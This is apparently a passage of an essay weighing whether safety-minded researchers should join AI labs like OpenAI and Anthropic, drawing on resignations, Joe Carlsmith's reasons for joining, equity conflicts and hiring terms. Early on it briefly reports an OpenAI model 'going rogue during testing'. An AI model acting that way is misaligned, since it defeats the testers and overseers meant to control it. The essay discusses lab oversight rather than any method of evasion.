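David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is harder for OpenAI to explain away than Campbell's, because he worked so close to its launches. In three and a half years at the company, he led the safety team's work on transparency and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Outsiders relied on documents like these to judge how careful OpenAI was, and Robinson had concluded that it was not careful enough.

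He explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the failures from that approach get more dangerous as the models improve. His example was the company's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, but he thought they lacked enough time and care as the company rushed from one launch to the next.

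Robinson thought fixing this would take more than another rule. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and put several layers of protection between a single human error and a disaster. Constantin quotes him as writing that AI companies don't know how to work like this, "but other people do".

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are extra safeguards, but Robinson's main complaint was about pace. The cancellation of the Astra launch, in the same week as his essay, is better evidence against that complaint. One cancellation can't show that the company had stopped sprinting, but it suggests that his picture of the company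 was incomplete.

Robinson's career also suggests that safety staff may have more say over a lab's rules than over its schedule. He led the writing of the framework, but by his own account the launches still came too fast for the care he thought they needed.

Some readers questioned his motives. 凤凰网 quotes a commenter who mocked AI employees for speaking freely only after they had made enough money, and another who wanted everyone publishing such a letter to disclose their shares. Disclosure would be useful, but owning shares wouldn't necessarily count against the writers, because a former employee who still holds them can lose money if the criticism hurts the company.

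### Why outsiders seldom know

Most of the testimony that safety teams have little influence comes from people who have left the labs. This skews the record, because someone who persuades a lab to delay a model has little reason to announce it and may not be allowed to. Outsiders may mistake the delay for an ordinary engineering problem. Labs can skew the record the other way by attributing a delay to caution when the model wasn't ready.

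Even departures are hard to interpret. Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* argued over whether people had left the labs in protest. One counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. Another had talked to many people who left leading labs over a lack of caution, and said that most had not criticised their employers directly. They had mainly found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere.

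OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn may have made its remaining staff more guarded. The company said the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and damaged the trust its work required. The researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify a step as serious as dismissal. If colleagues believe the researchers' account, true or not, they will probably ask the company for less.

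None of these cases clearly meets the test for inside influence, though the cancelled Astra launch comes close. The critics' third step is therefore plausible but unproven for much of OpenAI's recent history, and the evidence about Anthropic and Google DeepMind is too limited to judge it for those labs.

80,000 Hours recommends some lab roles, but says that wanting to change a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take one, although it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. Employees can complain internally, blow the whistle or resign, but 80,000 Hours thinks that in many cases this won't make a difference and could backfire. Some of the people it consulted were more worried that new recruits would come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do.

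## What does one more person joining add or cost?

A safety team will normally carry on even if someone turns down its job offer, so the useful comparison for that person is between the lab if they join and the lab if they decline.

One more person joining a safety team may add little to the lab's legitimacy even if the team as a whole adds a lot, because much of the credit probably comes from having a team at all. A twenty-sixth member of Superalignment would hardly have changed what outsiders thought of OpenAI. But a well-known recruit might change what outsiders think of a lab, because the lab can announce the name and the recruit's admirers may take the move as an endorsement.

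### A sum with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented, and the sum is useful only for seeing which assumptions matter.

Suppose a safety team does 30 units of harm through misplaced trust and has a probability p of changing a decision worth 600 units. It breaks even when p is 30/600, or 5%. If the team also publishes research worth 12 units whatever the lab decides, the threshold drops to 3%. If a team that changes the decision has earned its trust, the 30 units count only when the team fails. Without the research, that lowers the threshold only slightly, from 5% to about 4.8%.

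Now take two candidates, one junior and one famous, and compare each with whoever would get the job if they declined.

| Who takes the job | Harm from misplaced trust | Added chance of changing the decision | Expected benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior candidate | 0.1 | 0.2 points | 1.2 | +1.1 |
| Next in line for the junior job | 0.1 | 0.15 points | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| Famous candidate | 10 | 2 points | 12 | +2 |
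| Next in line for the famous candidate's job | 1 | 1 point | 6 | +5 |

The junior candidate does 0.3 units of good by accepting. Misplaced trust cancels out because the candidate and the next in line would add the same tiny amount, so the result depends entirely on who is better at the job. If the next in line would have added 0.25 points, accepting would do 0.3 units of harm.

In this example, the famous candidate does 3 units of net harm by accepting, despite being twice as likely as the next in line to change the decision. Their name brings 9 extra units of misplaced trust, while their influence brings only 6 extra units of benefit. To break even, they would need to raise the chance of changing the decision by 1.5 points more than the next in line would. This assumes that somebody else would fill the post. If it would otherwise stay empty, the famous candidate does 2 units of net good.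 The common defence that someone else would take the job anyway therefore counts against a famous recruit here, because the replacement would not be famous.

Twenty-five junior hires together account for only 2.5 of the team's 30 units of harm. The other 27.5 come from the team's existence, and no candidate counts them as part of their own contribution, although the team exists only because people keep accepting the jobs. A candidate who expects similar people to reason the same way could fairly ask what would happen if they all refused, and the relevant test would then be the team's 5%.

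### Would someone else take the job?

80,000 Hours gives little weight to the replaceability argument, at least as an excuse for doing harmful work. Hiring is imperfect, but an offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the job better than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, and if so, one more willing person means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work, even if someone else would do it otherwise.

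Safety teams have a surplus of applicants, so they may be an exception to the talent shortage. But the next applicant may not be as good or as cautious. If the most worried candidates all refuse, the lab will fill its posts with people who worry less, and fewer people inside will object when something goes wrong. A blogger at Chat GPT Is Eating the World raised a similar doubt about resigning in *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), asking whether Coxon could have done more by helping Anthropic from within.

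Critics reply that cautious people may drift towards their colleagues' views, although 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely at companies that take the risks at least somewhat seriously. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, reported something close to this drift. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* quotes him as writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organisation. He described no specific incidents, so it is hard to tell what he or the company had given up.

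Samuel Marks, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that more senior employees of AI developers tend to be more concerned about extinction. That could reflect who joined early, but it is not what one would expect if years at a lab made people think AI is safe. Their views are more likely to drift on what to do about the danger. Someone can stay just as frightened and gradually accept that their own lab has to keep building because its rivals are worse. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he sometimes sensed an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

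### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for going

Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest account of this choice by someone who then took the job. He is a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how the model should behave. He had written about AI risk for years, so he was closer to the famous hire than the junior one, at least among people who follow AI safety.

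Carlsmith wrote that AI companies were building a technology with a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might cause the disaster. He didn't think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for superintelligence. He thought that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any company to build it with current knowledge.

He went anyway because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help, though he was not confident. Like Karnofsky, he believed a lab at the frontier could do things for safety that others couldn't, and he thought Anthropic did more good than harm on balance. But he was wary of relying on the company to do such things even if it crippled its business. He also wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about from a distance. Even if Anthropic were harmful overall, he thought, a particular job there could still be worth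 doing, such as Hubinger's safety research.

Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and leaves other organisations short of staff. Carlsmith accepted that he was making this worse by joining. He also granted that safety-minded recruits signal more approval of a company than they feel, and so promote trust it hasn't earned. He responded by stating how much he approved of Anthropic. He felt better about it than about some of its competitors, so the signal was partly accurate, but he expected to disagree with its leaders about the danger of misalignment and perhaps about regulation. He said he would not consider it his job to defend the company.

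This is a good answer for people who read it. But people who only hear that someone known for worrying about AI risk has joined Anthropic will get the endorsement without the qualifications, and they are probably the larger group. One commenter also noticed that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's views, while the company's lobbying did not appear to follow them. If so, his candour did more to correct the public's view of him than its view of Anthropic.

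### Equity as a conflict of interest

Labs pay staff partly in shares, so an employee who persuades the company to delay a profitable model may lose money. By September 2026 the sums were very large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

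A commenter asked Carlsmith why he would accept equity in a job where he might have to conclude that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict, since equity could bias his judgement or simply give him interests that differed from everyone else's. He thought the conflict was worst for executives, who have the most shares and the most influence. He weighed this against the good he could do by donating the money, as well as security, family and the freedom to fund his own work later. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question open.

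Another Anthropic employee replied that equity had almost no effect on his decisions, and that his friends, his status and the pleasure of being in the know biased him much more. He may be right about their relative strength, but as someone pointed out to him, his not noticing an effect from equity is poor evidence that there is none.

Some staff have pledged shares to charity, and Anthropic has matched donations. A binding pledge removes the personal profit, but some conflict remains because the donor still wants the charity to receive more. Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove more of the conflict. Carlsmith worried about a version of this in which safety staff also earned less than colleagues who make models more powerful, because that would push some researchers towards that work.

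Holding shares can even help in an internal argument. Colleagues will find it hard to dismiss an employee as having nothing at stake if that employee says a launch should wait and will lose money from the delay as they will. Outsiders can't easily tell what is good for a lab's share price, so they find an adviser without shares simpler to trust.

### Coxon leaves, and Hubinger and Marks agree

Coxon's resignation tested what people inside a lab can do to correct the trust placed in it. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had never been on a safety team. He had spent nearly three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. On the evening of September 8, 2026, California time, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X and said that neither company was acting responsibly.

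He said that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. That comparison counts against the hope that hiring cautious people will be enough. He also wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

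Coxon told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026).

People who lead Anthropic's safety work then publicly agreed with much of this. Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Marks, who said he was speaking for himself, wrote that developers had methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that could reliably align them. He wrote that many staff desperately wanted to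 slow down, but that everyone kept going because of commercial incentives and the fear of less responsible rivals. Both men stayed at Anthropic, and Marks wrote that he worked there because he hoped to make extinction less likely.

According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Dario Amodei told CNN five days after Coxon's posts that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, Amodei had published an essay on pacing AI development. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had "cost nothing and changed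 nothing", which was a harsh judgment to make on the same day.

#### Did the candour reduce misplaced trust?

On one reading, Hubinger's years at the company gave him the standing to undo some of the legitimacy his team had lent it. An outsider might have assumed that a lab with so many alignment researchers must have a plan, until Hubinger, who was in charge of the research, wrote that it didn't. Coxon alone could not have corrected that assumption as well, because he worked on something else.

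Some people thought worse of the lab. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport accused Anthropic's staff of bragging about building something they considered a weapon. He doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent, but he called a consumer boycott a good start and suggested Congress might act next. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty.

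It is hard to say how much of that reaction was due to Hubinger and Marks. Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg cites support from insiders as one difference, but he also says that the public was already angry about data centres and that a popular claim can spread because it is popular.

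Candour may instead make Anthropic look better. Few companies have senior staff who will say in public that their product might kill everyone, and a reader could decide that people this honest are the right ones to build it. Stanciuc thought the exchange exposed a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seemed to believe that if they stopped alone, someone less worried would take the lead. Hubinger encouraged a charitable view in his post by vouching for the company's intentions while admitting that the company had no plan. Even Coxon ranked Anthropic above OpenAI. That ranking may be right but still misleading. Gonzales notes that the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, but gave both companies a D+ for existential safety.

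Being open about the risk of extinction also didn't stop Anthropic from seeking investors. According to October 2026 headlines on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page, the company listed the end of humanity among the risk factors in its share-sale filing.

The two readings are compatible, because believing that a lab is honest differs from believing that it is safe. The candour probably made some people think Anthropic more honest but less safe. It reduces the harm critics worry about only where people act on their doubts about safety, for example by regulating the lab or turning down a job there. Hubinger and Marks also described a danger common to every lab, which puts Anthropic at little disadvantage against its competitors. Naming a particular decision that Anthropic made over its safety staff's objections would have been a harder test of candour, and neither did that in his post.

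### What a candidate can ask for

The recruits who add the most to a lab's reputation also have the most bargaining power. A famous researcher may be able to get written terms that a junior one can only ask about, but the junior candidate still learns something from how the lab answers.

It is most useful to ask whether the team can delay a launch, who can overrule it, and when it last got its way. A team that has a veto and uses it earns more of the trust it attracts. A veto that exists only on paper is worth less, because executives can rewrite the rules or dissolve the team. Past cases may be confidential, so a candidate may have to rely on the word of people who want to hire them.

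Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team learned that a promise of compute needs a clear definition. A candidate who is promised a share of the lab's compute should ask what total the share is taken from, when the chips will arrive, how good they are, and who can refuse the team's requests to use them. Clear terms make it easier to see when the lab is taking credit for resources it hasn't supplied. But even a team that gets all the compute it was promised may have no say over launches, and outsiders may trust the lab more if it advertises the team's budget.

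An employee who is free to publish and criticise can correct a false impression while still employed. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed on what he could write. He needs the company's approval to write about his own work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep its communications staff informed. He said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Such an agreement can't remove the social pressure to be kind about colleagues, and it doesn't let an employee reveal trade secrets, which may include the decision an outsider most needs to know about.

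Exit terms are worth reviewing with a lawyer before the first day, because OpenAI once tied departing employees' vested shares to their silence. A written promise that employees will keep their vested shares even if they criticize the lab makes it more likely that outsiders will hear if the safety team is failing. It doesn't stop outsiders from coming to trust the lab more in the meantime, and 80,000 Hours warns that a lab could pressure former staff in other ways.

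A candidate offered equity can ask for cash instead, pledge the shares, or disclose them whenever they speak about the lab. Coxon said Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, so a recruit could also set a date in the fifth month to decide whether to stay, before any shares vest. But refusing shares may make someone's praise of the lab more believable, which is a problem if the praise is mistaken.

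A candidate can decide in advance what would make them leave, write it down and give it to a friend outside the industry. The list might include a launch that goes ahead after a failed safety test, a broken compute promise or pressure to stay quiet. This guards against drift better than a general intention to stay alert, because they wrote the list before making friends at the lab or getting used to the salary. It works less well against gradual change, when no single step is bad enough to count. It also can't settle hard cases beforehand. When an interviewer asked Karnofsky what level of capability would make him halt development, he said no single level would decide it, and that in the grey area he would want to know what a pause could achieve.

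A new hire's private list of conditions for staying does nothing to correct misplaced trust in the lab until the person leaves, and little even then if they leave quietly. Publishing the list on joining would let outsiders see how conditional the endorsement is and notice if a condition failed and the person stayed.
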